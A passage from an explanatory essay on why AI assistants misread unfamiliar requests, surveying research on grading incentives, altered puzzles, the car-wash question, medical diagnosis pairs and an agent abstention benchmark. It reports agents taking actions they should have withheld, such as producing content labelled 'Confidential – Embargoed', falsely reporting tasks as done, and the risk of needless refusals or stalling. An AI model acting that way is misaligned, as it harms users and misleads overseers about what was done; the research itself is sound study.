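Grading may also teach a model to attempt an answer when it should ask a question or admit that it can't help. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument about factual questions, to which models often give plausible but false answers.

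Most tests award 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores, however small *p* is. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions about the birthdays of obscure people, and a model has learned none of the answers. If it picks dates at random, it will score about 3 points and make about 997 false statements. If it answers "I don't know" every time, it will make no false statements but will score 0 and rank lower.

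Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a rubric that may give partial credit. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and passes if its patch satisfies a set of tests. Repairing software is closer to carrying out a user's request than answering a quiz is, and a model that stops to ask what the software should do fails because it has no patch to submit.

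As a remedy, they suggest stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. Answering then beats "I don't know" when

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0$$

which is true exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. A target of 50 per cent means a penalty of 1 point, and a target of 90 per cent means a penalty of 9. (For 75 per cent the paper gives a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) A model that is 80 per cent sure would expect to gain 0.2 points by answering under the 75 per cent target and to lose 1 point under the 90 per cent target.

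This is Chow's rule for abstaining, expressed in exam marks. Under ordinary grading, an error scores no worse than an abstention, so Chow's rule puts the threshold for acting at zero.

### How far the argument applies to goals

Kalai and colleagues also explain why false statements arise in pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from a large body of text. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. A model can't work out a birthday it hasn't learned, because nothing else about a person reveals the date.

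Unlike a stranger's birthday, most goals can be inferred from the wording of a request. A model that has never seen a request to pass a ticket to a sister can still work out what it means, so this part of the argument gives little reason to expect misread goals. It may apply to private conventions. If "do the Friday thing" means something only in one office, a model can't infer that meaning from the words.

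Kalai and colleagues explicitly leave misread intentions out of their definition of an error. In their example, a user who means landlines asks about phones, and the model answers about mobile phones. Their definition considers only the question and answer, and nobody could identify the misreading from those alone.

The argument about grading carries over better. In its formal version, the model doesn't know which answers the grader will accept, and a user's unstated intention can create the same uncertainty. For "I need to change my Friday booking", the assistant gave a 52 per cent probability to a new date and 44 per cent to a new seat. If the test accepts only the change the user had in mind and gives no credit for asking, changing the date scores 0.52 points on average and asking scores 0. The model therefore scores higher by guessing, even though one question would have established which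 change the user wanted.

Kalai and colleagues define right-or-wrong grading so that at least one response to every question scores 1 and every abstention scores 0. This is reasonable for an exam, but it amounts to the closed-world assumption, since the right response is always among the attempts. An unfamiliar request can break that assumption. If a user asks to transfer a ticket and the assistant has no transfer tool, then cancelling the ticket, changing the date and saying it can't help would all score 0. A model certain that it couldn't help would gain nothing from either guessing or saying so, but a model that saw even a 1 per cent chance that cancelling would score 1 would have a reason to cancel. A model trained only on tasks with a solution might never have learned that "I can't do this" can be the best response.

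The paper doesn't measure how much of any model's behaviour these incentives explain. Public benchmarks are only part of what shapes a model, and developers can reward questions in their own training. Rewarding caution alone would create the opposite problem. Schneier on Security warns that a test counting only unwanted actions would give a perfect score to a model that stalled, refused or endlessly asked for clarification.

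### A strong preference and a missing goal

A language model differs from the travel assistant if it merely prefers familiar readings, because enough evidence can overcome a preference. Earlier, ten messages that each mentioned the sister made the classifier more certain of a cancellation, since it had no hypothesis about transfers. Suppose a language model includes that hypothesis but initially treats a cancellation as 1,000 times as likely. With the same figures as before, each mention of the sister is four times as likely from a person who wants a transfer as from a person who wants to cancel. Five such messages make the two goals about equally probable, and after ten, a transfer is more than 1,000 times as likely as a cancellation.

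A plain correction could do this in one step, though no sentence is strong enough to do it for the classifier. For example, practically nobody who wanted a cancellation would write "I don't want to cancel, I want my sister to fly instead".

Zhang and colleagues had five models answer each question up to 32 times and counted only the best answer. Four of the five scored close to 90 out of 100 or higher, which fits the idea of a preference because it suggests that the models could produce the right response but often produced another. The test is generous, though, because a response that appears only 7 per cent of the time has a 90 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 32 attempts, and a user normally gets the first attempt.

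Another of their questions is closer to the case of a missing goal. A cup full of water weighs 150 grams, and 100 grams after two-thirds of the water is poured out. The question asks for the weight of the empty cup and offers 25, 35, 45 or 55 grams. Claude Opus 4 correctly worked out 75 grams, noticed that this was not an option and chose 45 as "a reasonable middle value". (Zhang and colleagues describe this as choosing the closest wrong option, although 55 is closer.) The model treated the list as complete even though it had seen that the right answer was missing, but it did explain the substitution.

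More reasoning did not reliably help with flawed questions, such as those with no correct option. Zhang and colleagues found that models which reason at length before answering generally did better on the whole test. But on flawed questions in English, the reasoning version of the large Qwen3 model scored 6 out of 100 and the ordinary version 35, even though the reasoning version did better overall. Perhaps the extra reasoning gave it more chances to find a justification for one of the options. Other reasoning models did far better, with o3-mini at 63 and GPT-OSS-120B at 66, so the cause may be how developers trained each model. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

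The difference between a preference and a missing goal may also matter less to the user than it does in theory. After one message, the odds in the example are still 250 to 1 in favour of cancelling. If the model cancels and replies "All done!", she has no reason to send the other nine messages. If the model lacks a transfer tool, further evidence improves only its understanding, so the best it can do is tell her that it can't make the transfer.

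### What developers say they want

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules relevant to this question. OpenAI calls the Model Spec its "formal framework for model behavior" in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), and its release notes describe it as an outline of intended behaviour. Such rules are evidence of what a company wants, but a model may not follow them.

In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) lists misunderstanding the task among the ways an assistant might pursue the wrong goal. In its example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. OpenAI wants the assistant to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. This advice mainly addresses underspecified requests, because an assistant that can delete files can presumably also sort them into folders.

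An earlier version had a similar rule, headed "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists it as a guideline, the category with the least authority in OpenAI's ranking. So an airline that wanted quick replies could presumably tell its assistant to ask fewer clarifying questions.

Other parts of the Spec matter more for a ticket transfer. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles for agents, under which an assistant should act only within limits the user has explicitly or implicitly agreed to, prefer reversible actions, and disclose irreversible ones. In August 2026, it added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle false premises.

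Anthropic addresses substitution more directly in its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. Anthropic asks Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. If Claude helps with only part of a task, it should make clear where it falls short, and it should not pass off a weaker result as its best work. It also should not do something different from what the user requested unless the user asks it to. Even when a company has restricted Claude's purpose, Anthropic wants Claude to tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere.

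These rules would prevent deliberate substitutions. They do less about a confident misreading, because an assistant that has mistaken the user's request for a cancellation won't detect any shortfall to disclose. Requiring the assistant to disclose irreversible actions is more robust, because it would have to write "I have cancelled your ticket and can't undo it" even if it had misunderstood her, and she would learn at once that something had gone wrong.

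### What each view predicts

The two views lead to different expectations about experiments and real use.

| Situation | If the limit has gone | If a limit remains |
|---|---|---|
| A familiar problem with one important change | Models do about as well as on new problems of similar difficulty, and their errors vary | Errors tend to match the answer to the original problem |
| A request that needs a missing tool | The assistant explains what it can't do | The assistant uses the nearest tool, and may report success |
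| Real use | Misreadings come mostly from missing information, and one correction usually settles them | Misreadings lean towards common tasks, and some return after a correction |

If an assistant still has a limited set of goals, testing different remedies should show why. If the model merely prefers the usual reading of a familiar problem, pointing out what has changed should help. If it understood the request but couldn't carry it out, a new tool should help. If its instructions were too narrow, adding a line about unsupported requests should help. If the cause is how responses were graded in training, models given credit for asking questions and admitting their limits when justified should substitute a familiar goal less often, even with the same tools and instructions.

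Researchers can make most of these changes one at a time in an experiment. In records of real use, several causes may be present at once, and a user who gives up without saying so can look much like one who got what she wanted.

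## Experiments with requests that look familiar but are not

Researchers can create requests like the message about the sister by changing a detail in a famous puzzle that almost certainly appeared in language models' training data. The change makes the usual answer wrong, so researchers can check whether a model solves the new puzzle or the old one. A model that tends to assume familiar goals should often solve the old one.

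### Riddles without a trick

In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The trick is that Sunday is the name of his horse. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, so the answer is simply that Monday follows Sunday. A model that still brings up the horse is answering the original riddle instead of the altered one.

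The researchers gave all 60 riddles to nine language models, ten times each, and asked for one definitive answer with a one-sentence explanation. They also gave 100 people six riddles each, three of each kind, to answer on paper without a time limit. The models solved 84.9 per cent of the real riddles but 50.7 per cent of the altered ones, while people solved 50.5 per cent of the real riddles and 80.5 per cent of the altered ones.

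In 90.8 per cent of their errors on altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick when there was none. The marking may understate the problem because it accepted any logically valid answer. A model got the point for answering that the cowboy's horse was called Sunday and left on a Monday, although the answer plainly came from the old riddle. Including correct answers, the models responded as if there were a trick in 49.7 per cent of the altered riddles, compared with 11.6 per cent for people.

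To test whether memory was responsible, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40 per cent of each real riddle's words and asked it to continue word for word.

| Model | Real riddles recalled almost word for word | Real riddles solved | Altered riddles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 98% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94% | 47% |
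| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78% | 39% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89% | 46% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 75% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73% | 50% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 74% | 51% |

The more closely a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve an altered version. An increase of one standard deviation in this measure multiplied the odds of solving the original by 1.43 and the odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. Starting from a 50 per cent chance, that would raise the chance of solving the original to 59 per cent and lower the chance of solving the altered version to 43 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, did much better on the altered riddles than Claude Opus 4.6, which was familiar with far more of the originals.

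Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still solved 86 per cent of the altered ones, more than people did. So a model can recall the original answer without giving it to an altered riddle. This result counts against any claim that language models in general can't tell original riddles from altered ones.

The comparison with people is also less even than it looks. The researchers excluded eight answers because the person already knew the riddle, so nearly all the remaining answers came from people who had no old solution to remember. Someone familiar with the original cowboy riddle might well mention the horse too.

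### The same logic in unfamiliar words

The link between memory and failure is only a correlation, and altered versions of famous riddles may happen to be more confusing for other reasons. A better check is to keep the logic of an altered puzzle and change everything else, so that it no longer resembles the famous one.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with small edits. In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

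In the original puzzle, the chameleons can't all become the same colour. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, so the difference between the numbers of any two colours either stays the same or changes by three. For only one colour to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so their difference must have been a multiple of three from the start. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, so this is impossible. The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13 and doesn't require this argument, because the 15 purple ones can pair off with the 15 yellow ones and all turn maroon.

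OpenAI's o1 model answered the altered puzzle correctly, but it did so by reusing the original puzzle's argument about remainders and finding that it no longer ruled anything out. It never mentioned the simpler method of pairing off. In many other cases, reusing the original argument led to a wrong answer. By the paper's counts, o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. Of those wrong answers, 32 contained material from the original, and in 22 of them the model gave almost exactly the original solution.

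For 64 of the altered puzzles, Malek and colleagues then made a third version with the same logic in a new setting. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans who switch teams when they meet. The table shows five of the nine models.

| Model | Original puzzle | Altered puzzle | Altered puzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
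| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models did better in the new setting, by 5 to 19 percentage points. This is good evidence that resemblance to the famous puzzle causes errors, since the reasoning required is the same. The evidence isn't perfect, because two language models drafted the new versions and may have made some of them clearer. Resemblance also can't be the whole explanation, since o1 still failed 41 per cent of the puzzles in the new setting, although the answers were supposed to be obvious.

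### Whether reasoning helps

Many assistants have a mode in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which should help them detect that a puzzle has changed. Fascendini and colleagues state that none of the nine models they tested used this mode, but they mention switching it off for only one.

*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared models with and without extended reasoning. One of its 80 altered puzzles was based on Fibonacci's rabbits, in which a pair breeds every month and the population follows the Fibonacci sequence. In the altered version, the first pair is permanently infertile, so the population never grows. The model gave this answer without extended reasoning, but with it, the model dismissed that reading as trivial, decided that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and worked out the Fibonacci sequence. Another puzzle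 included an explicit statement that it was not a Tower of Hanoi problem (a classic puzzle about moving discs between pegs), which a model treated as a typo.

The table's middle column shows how often a model recognized the changed conditions early in its response, as judged by another language model.

| Model | Took in the conditions, reasoning off → on | Correct answer, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
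| Qwen3-32B | 84% → 96% | 68% → 37% |
| Qwen3-235B | 86% → 97% | 65% → 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% → 80% | 73% → 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% → 94% | 66% → 66% |

With reasoning on, the two Qwen3 models identified the altered conditions more often but answered correctly much less often. They interpreted the puzzle correctly, then abandoned that interpretation as they reasoned. Jang and colleagues traced this by comparing each paragraph of a response with the solutions to the old and new puzzles. Accuracy fell little until about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the old solution, then dropped sharply. In responses that ended in a wrong answer, the share of such paragraphs grew as the reasoning went on.

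A tight limit on reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on altered problems from a mathematics competition from 30 to 51 per cent, but lowered its accuracy on the original problems from 73 to 29 per cent. To use the limit only where it helps, a developer would have to know beforehand which problems had been altered.

Other studies seem to show that reasoning helps. In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variants of 25 classic puzzles. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 solved 60 per cent of them and GPT-4o solved 30 per cent. Reasoning models from Google and Anthropic beat their ordinary counterparts by 10 and 8 points. But each pair consists of two different models, and o3 is better than GPT-4o at many things besides reasoning at length. Jang and colleagues isolate the effect of reasoning better where they switch it on and off in a single model. In their tests,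 Gemini 2.5 Flash did equally well either way, so reasoning doesn't always do harm. It hurt some models and not others, as it did in Inverse IFEval, the test of instructions that go against training habits, so how developers trained the reasoning probably matters more than whether a model uses it.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues also tried a more careful prompt, telling models to read the problem twice, assume nothing it didn't state, and check the answer against the original question. Five small open models gained between 5 and 10 percentage points. The best of them still solved only 56 per cent of the variants, up from 50 per cent.

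### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026, a question spread across social media: if you want to wash your car and the car wash is 50 metres away, should you walk or drive? *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. It also cites a later test by the company Opper AI, in which only 5 of 53 models answered correctly every time.

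Whether to walk or drive a short distance is an everyday question, not an altered version of a famous puzzle. The sensible answer is usually to walk, but that defeats the user's purpose here because the car has to be at the car wash. This makes the question a closer match to the ticket transfer than any riddle is.

Li and colleagues measured how much weight models gave to the purpose. For seven open models, they computed a score from the probabilities of the two answers,

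$$s(d) = \log P(\text{walk} \mid d) - \log P(\text{drive} \mid d)$$

at 14 distances *d* from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They did the same for trips to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if it is near. If a model treated the car's presence as a requirement, its car-wash score would be below zero at every distance. Instead, the car-wash scores fell with distance in much the same way as the coffee-shop scores:

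$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d) \approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d) + \delta$$

The shift δ averaged between −2.0 and −10.1, depending on the model. Suppose a model has a coffee-shop score of 8 at 50 metres and a shift of −5. Its car-wash score is then 3, so it favours walking by about 20 to 1. At two kilometres the coffee-shop score might be 2, which makes the car-wash score −3, and the model recommends driving. Six of the seven models recommended walking at 100 metres in every phrasing and switched to driving only at distances between 200 metres and 3 kilometres.

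Mentioning the user's purpose moved every one of these models towards driving, so they did take it into account. But their answers also depended on the short distance, when the purpose alone should have decided them. This looks more like a strong bias towards a familiar reading than a failure to register the goal.

The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, recommended driving, but its scores followed the same pattern. They were just less favourable to walking in general, even to a coffee shop ten metres away. A test with only the car-wash question would have given the model full marks for understanding.

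For this reason, Li and colleagues built 100 pairs of scenarios that differ by a tiny edit. In one pair, the edit only changes a couch, which is too heavy to carry, into a lamp. A model has to choose the more cumbersome option for the couch and the easy one for the lamp. They define its selectivity as

$$S = P(\text{cumbersome} \mid \text{needed}) - P(\text{cumbersome} \mid \text{not needed})$$

A model that always chooses the cumbersome option is right whenever that option is needed, but its selectivity is zero. The table shows four of the ten models.

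| | Cumbersome option when needed | Cumbersome option when not needed | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99% | 12% | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 96% | 10% | 0.87 |

All ten models made more mistakes by applying a requirement that wasn't there than by missing one that was. The only kind of requirement they still often missed was the car-wash type, where something has to be present at the destination. For other kinds, training a model only on traps might lead it to treat ordinary requests as traps, an error similar to false rejection. The human figures somewhat overstate how well people do, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

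The same worry applies to prompts that seem to solve the problem. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the car-wash question 20 times under each of several prompts. With no extra instructions, the model never said to drive. When it had to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering, it said to drive 85 per cent of the time. When it was instead given details about the car and where it was parked, it did so only 30 per cent of the time. Stating the goal first seems a sensible habit for an assistant, but because the right answer to this question is always "drive", the test can't show whether the model understood the goal or just became more likely to recommend driving. In the paired scenarios, only one of twelve planned comparisons between prompts showed an improvement in selectivity.

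The benefit may also disappear in a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) repeated the test on Claude Sonnet 4.6. On its own, the same method produced the right answer in all 100 trials of a follow-up check. Inside two longer prompts like those companies use in their products, it did so in 0 and 6 of 20 trials. Only two of those six answers mentioned that the car had to be there. Another five responses mentioned this but did not recommend driving.

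### Noticing a problem and carrying on

In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) studied this last pattern on a larger scale. They wrote 1,145 requests for help with plans that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refuelling a battery-electric car at a petrol station. Each request includes prices, distances or times that suggest a calculation is needed, but the right response is to point out that the plan is impossible. These requests resemble unfamiliar ones in that no answer of the expected kind is correct.

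The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8 per cent of cases. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5 per cent, and eight models in less than 30 per cent. Models tended to fail more often when a request contained more numbers. Wu and colleagues revised the requests with the help of a strong model and kept versions that it got wrong, so these rates don't estimate how often assistants fail in daily life.

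The kinds of failure are more informative than the totals. Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without objecting in 31 per cent of cases, and in another 13.5 per cent recognised the problem but complied anyway. For GLM-5.1, a Chinese model, recognising the problem and complying was the most common outcome, at 44 per cent. The models could often supply the relevant facts when asked about them outside the task. A model may therefore know that a slotted spoon won't hold water and still plan to carry water in one, though the user at least gets a warning if the model mentions the problem.

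Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in these experiments. Developers have since released stronger models, which may not fail at the same rates, given Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the riddles.

### A symptom that changes the diagnosis

Missing an altered detail matters more when a patient's treatment depends on it. For *MedEinst* (2026), Chen, Zhu and colleagues built 5,383 pairs of patient descriptions covering 49 diseases. The first description is a typical case of one disease. The second keeps most of the text but replaces the decisive findings with ones that point to a competing disease. Four experienced physicians checked 1,500 of the pairs and found 96 per cent of them sound.

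The main measure looks only at pairs in which the model diagnosed the typical case correctly. It is the share of these in which the model then gives the same diagnosis for the altered case:

$$R = P\left(\text{old diagnosis on altered case} \mid \text{correct on typical case}\right)$$

If a model diagnosed 4,000 typical cases correctly and repeated the diagnosis for 1,000 of their altered versions, its rate would be 25 per cent. The rate only includes pairs whose typical case the model diagnosed correctly, which excludes models that don't know the first disease. Chen and colleagues tested 17 language models and report that leading ones were highly accurate on typical cases but made this error at "severe" rates.

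They also found that GPT-5 ignored the decisive symptoms entirely in more than 35 per cent of its errors. In the errors where it acknowledged them, it analysed them too little in 43 per cent of cases and explained them away in 22 per cent. Explaining away a symptom to keep a diagnosis is much like deciding that infertile rabbits must be temporarily infertile.

Chen and colleagues picked records in which the two most likely diseases were almost equally probable. Such cases would be less common in an ordinary clinic. Both diseases are on the model's list of 49, so this is again a preference between known options rather than a missing goal.

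### When the oddity is a slip

People rarely ask about a cowboy who leaves town on the expected day, so a user who does may well have mistyped the classic riddle, in which the day turns out to be the name of his horse. If so, an assistant that gives the riddle's usual answer has given her what she wanted. Jang and colleagues concede that attributing an odd condition to a user's mistake is "not inherently incorrect".

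By Bayes' rule, reading an altered riddle as the classic one is correct when the alteration is more likely to be a slip than deliberate. Suppose 1,000 people type the cowboy riddle, and 990 of them want the classic version. About 20 of those 990 (2 per cent) write "Monday" at the end by accident, and the other 10 people write it on purpose. Two-thirds of the people who send the altered riddle have then made a slip, so a model that mentions the horse is usually right. In the experiment every alteration was deliberate, so the same habit was always wrong. Scores on altered riddles therefore exaggerate how much harm the habit does in ordinary use.

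The defence works less well for larger changes. A person can type the wrong day by accident, but hardly anyone accidentally writes that rabbits are permanently infertile, or adds a sentence to say that a puzzle isn't the Tower of Hanoi. One puzzle by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues falls somewhere in between. Three ants on a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the question is how likely two of them are to collide. The intended answer is zero, because they all walk the same way. Models answered three-quarters, which is right if each ant picks a direction at random. The puzzle's wording is so odd that many human readers would also suspect a mistake.

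Jang and colleagues tested the defence by adding notes to Qwen3-32B's responses that the problem contained no typing errors and that it must follow the instructions. On the altered competition problems, the most effective note raised accuracy from 30 to 43 per cent. Suspicion of slips therefore seems to explain part of the failure. But 43 per cent was only as good as the same model's result with reasoning off, and far below its 73 per cent on the original problems. (Some of the remaining gap may exist because the altered problems are harder.)

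In the car-wash question, the user has made no slip and has written exactly what she means, so reading every word literally leads to the right answer. The same is true of "Please pass my ticket to my sister", which nobody would write to ask for a cancellation.

Even when a slip is likely, an assistant can say how it has read the question. It could reply that Monday follows Sunday, and add that in the classic version he leaves on Sunday because that is his horse's name. Such a reply serves both kinds of user and adds only one sentence. Fascendini and colleagues asked for one definitive answer and excluded responses that hedged between several, so their figures don't measure how often a model would do this without those constraints. An assistant that is about to cancel a ticket can't cover both readings in one reply, so it has to decide whether to ask.

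## Experiments on when assistants act, ask or decline

An assistant that books travel or moves money has to decide whether to act on each request, ask a question or decline. Altered puzzles don't test this decision well, because most of them have an answer and a wrong answer changes nothing outside the conversation. A better test gives the assistant tools, includes some requests it shouldn't carry out, and counts needless refusals as well as wrong actions.

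### Tasks in pairs

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents such a test for AI agents, which are language models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments, with 541 tools for jobs such as sending email, deleting files and transferring money. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and decline or query the other. The two tasks differ in only one way, which may be the wording of the request, the data the agent will find or the tools it has. For example, one request asks the agent to send "the patient's record" to an email address without naming the patient.

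An agent passed the task it should not carry out only if it declined or asked a question and did not take the action. A program checked which tools the agent had used, and another language model, GPT-5.4, judged the wording of its final reply. Information-only tasks had no action to check, so GPT-5.4's judgement decided the result.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, which makes simple strategies useless. An agent that always acts passes every task it should carry out and fails every twin, so it passes no pairs. An agent that always refuses also passes no pairs. If an agent ignores the content and acts at random with probability *q*, it passes a pair with probability

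$$q(1-q) \le \frac{1}{4}$$

so it can't expect to pass more than 25 per cent. On an ordinary test in which half the tasks call for action, all three strategies would score about 50 per cent.

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models. The table shows three of them and the average.

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both tasks in a pair correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
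| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that was better at holding back than at acting. Its paired accuracy is almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but the better choice for an airline depends on how serious each kind of error is. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests and should decline 30. If the penalty is 0.5 for each failure to act and 1 for each failure to hold back, Gemini's error rates give a total of about 56 and Claude's about 120. If the penalty for each failure to hold back is 50, as with an irreversible cancellation, the totals are about 565 and 429, so Claude becomes the better choice. Paired accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, which helps expose trivial strategies but doesn't show which model suits a particular job.

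Being good at tasks did not make models good at declining them. Within a typical model, completing a task went with a very slightly lower chance of declining its twin (an average correlation of −0.10). Models with openly available weights acted correctly about as often as closed ones (81 against 80 per cent) but held back correctly less often (53 against 62 per cent). Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than older ones, whereas newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. The GPT-5 and DeepSeek models thus shifted from avoiding tasks towards doing them wrongly, which a developer who measured only completed tasks would record as progress.

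Each model attempted each task only once, and the margin of error on a model's paired score is about 5.5 points either way. Nobody measured how well people would do on the same tasks. Language models wrote the tasks and built the environments, although three people who checked 100 pairs judged between 94 and 98 per cent of them well designed.

### Missing tools are the easiest case

Agents did best when they lacked the tool a request needed and worst when two pieces of information conflicted. The travel assistant lacks the needed tool when a user asks it to transfer a ticket. If assistants tended to force every request into the nearest thing they can do, a missing tool should have been the hardest case. The table gives the share of pairs that the average model got right.

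| Reason to hold back | Example | Pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable tool | Send a Slack message with only email tools | 67% |
| A necessary tool fails | The third of four steps always returns an error | 56% |
| A danger appears during the task | Files in a temporary folder carry a "do not delete" label | 55% |
| Missing detail | Send "the patient's record", with no patient named | 51% |
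| Ambiguous action | "Clean up my Gmail" | 39% |
| High stakes | Post the user's salary in the company's Slack channel | 36% |
| Impossible combination | Fly to Paris on a flight that leaves from Paris | 33% |
| Conflicting evidence | The user says the meeting is at 2 pm, the calendar says 3 pm | 28% |

The strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, did better than the average, holding back on every missing-tool task whose twin they had completed. This is good evidence that a language model with a short list of tools need not behave like the travel assistant's classifier. Unlike the classifier, these models could compare the request with descriptions of their tools and explain that none would do.

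The result doesn't hold for all models. Under the same condition, GPT-5.5 held back on 78 per cent of missing-tool tasks and GPT-5.1 on 46 per cent. The test may also be easier than real use. The typical environment had 12 tools, and its developers had described each one for the agent. An agent connected to dozens of company systems would have to search a much longer list, with more tools that almost do what the user wants.

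Small models had much more trouble deciding what to do. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on requests that called for using a tool, asking for missing details or abstaining because no tool fitted. On their own, the models handled between 26 and 39 per cent of requests correctly. Adding an instruction that described the desired behaviour raised this to between 40.5 and 66 per cent.

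Cai and colleagues then supplied the missing detail or tool and checked whether the model finished the job. Without the added instruction, Llama 3.1 8B made the right initial decision in 26 per cent of cases, but went on to complete the follow-up in only 2 per cent of all cases. A correct question is therefore useful only if the model can act on the answer. Liu and colleagues could not observe this problem because their agents' questions received no reply.

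An assistant may be able to answer a request that is outside its purpose. The airline's assistant could write a poem or explain a tax form, but the airline may not want it to. Because the model can usually produce a fluent answer, it has to rely on its instructions to determine when to decline. Language models given a single purpose often still answer questions outside it, although reminding them of the purpose helps. An unwanted poem is probably a minor nuisance for the airline, but unwanted tax advice could be a serious problem.

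### Conflicts that agents see and ignore

In the hardest categories, the evidence conflicts or the constraints cannot all be met, yet the agent has all the tools it needs and can produce something that looks finished. In the category with incompatible constraints, models carried out about 90 per cent of the sound tasks but held back on only 41 per cent of the impossible ones.

Liu and colleagues found that in 74 per cent of failures where the problem emerged only while the agent was working, a tool had returned information that gave the agent reason to stop before it went ahead. GPT-5.4, for example, read out the label "Confidential – Embargoed" and then produced the protected content. Models also recommended plans that they had identified as unworkable.

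Some agents that went ahead behaved reasonably. If a user asks an assistant to forward the confirmation for a 2 pm meeting and the calendar shows it at 3 pm, a good human secretary might forward it and mention the difference. The test would fail an assistant that did this, because it acted without asking. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of proper abstention is a convention and that real organisations may set different rules. The 28 per cent for conflicting evidence therefore partly reflects how strict the test was, and a human comparison would have helped to show how much.

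The convention matters less for actions that nobody can undo. Chow's rule implies that an assistant should need more certainty before taking them, but the models showed no sign of this extra caution. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of the tasks that would have changed something and on 61.8 per cent of those that only asked for information, though other differences between the tasks may partly explain this result.

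### What agents do instead of holding back

Liu and colleagues sorted all the runs in which an agent should have held back by what the agent did and what it said:

| What the agent did | What it told the user | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Held back | That it was declining, or a question | 59.9% |
| Went ahead | That the task was done | 19.7% |
| Held back | No clear refusal or question | 17.8% |
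| Went ahead | That it had held back | 2.6% |

In about half of all failures, the agent completed the task and gave no sign of a problem. This resembles the travel assistant's "All done!", but it isn't always silent substitution. An agent substitutes a different task if it sends an email when the user asked for a Slack message and reports only that the message has gone. Emailing the wrong patient's record is still the right kind of task, but the agent has guessed a missing fact.

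In another 17.8 per cent of runs, the agent stopped without taking the action but didn't explain why. A user who reads a long account of the agent's work might wrongly assume that it finished. The agent's actions wouldn't directly harm her, though she might miss a deadline. Treating all failures as equally bad would overstate how often agents did something harmful.

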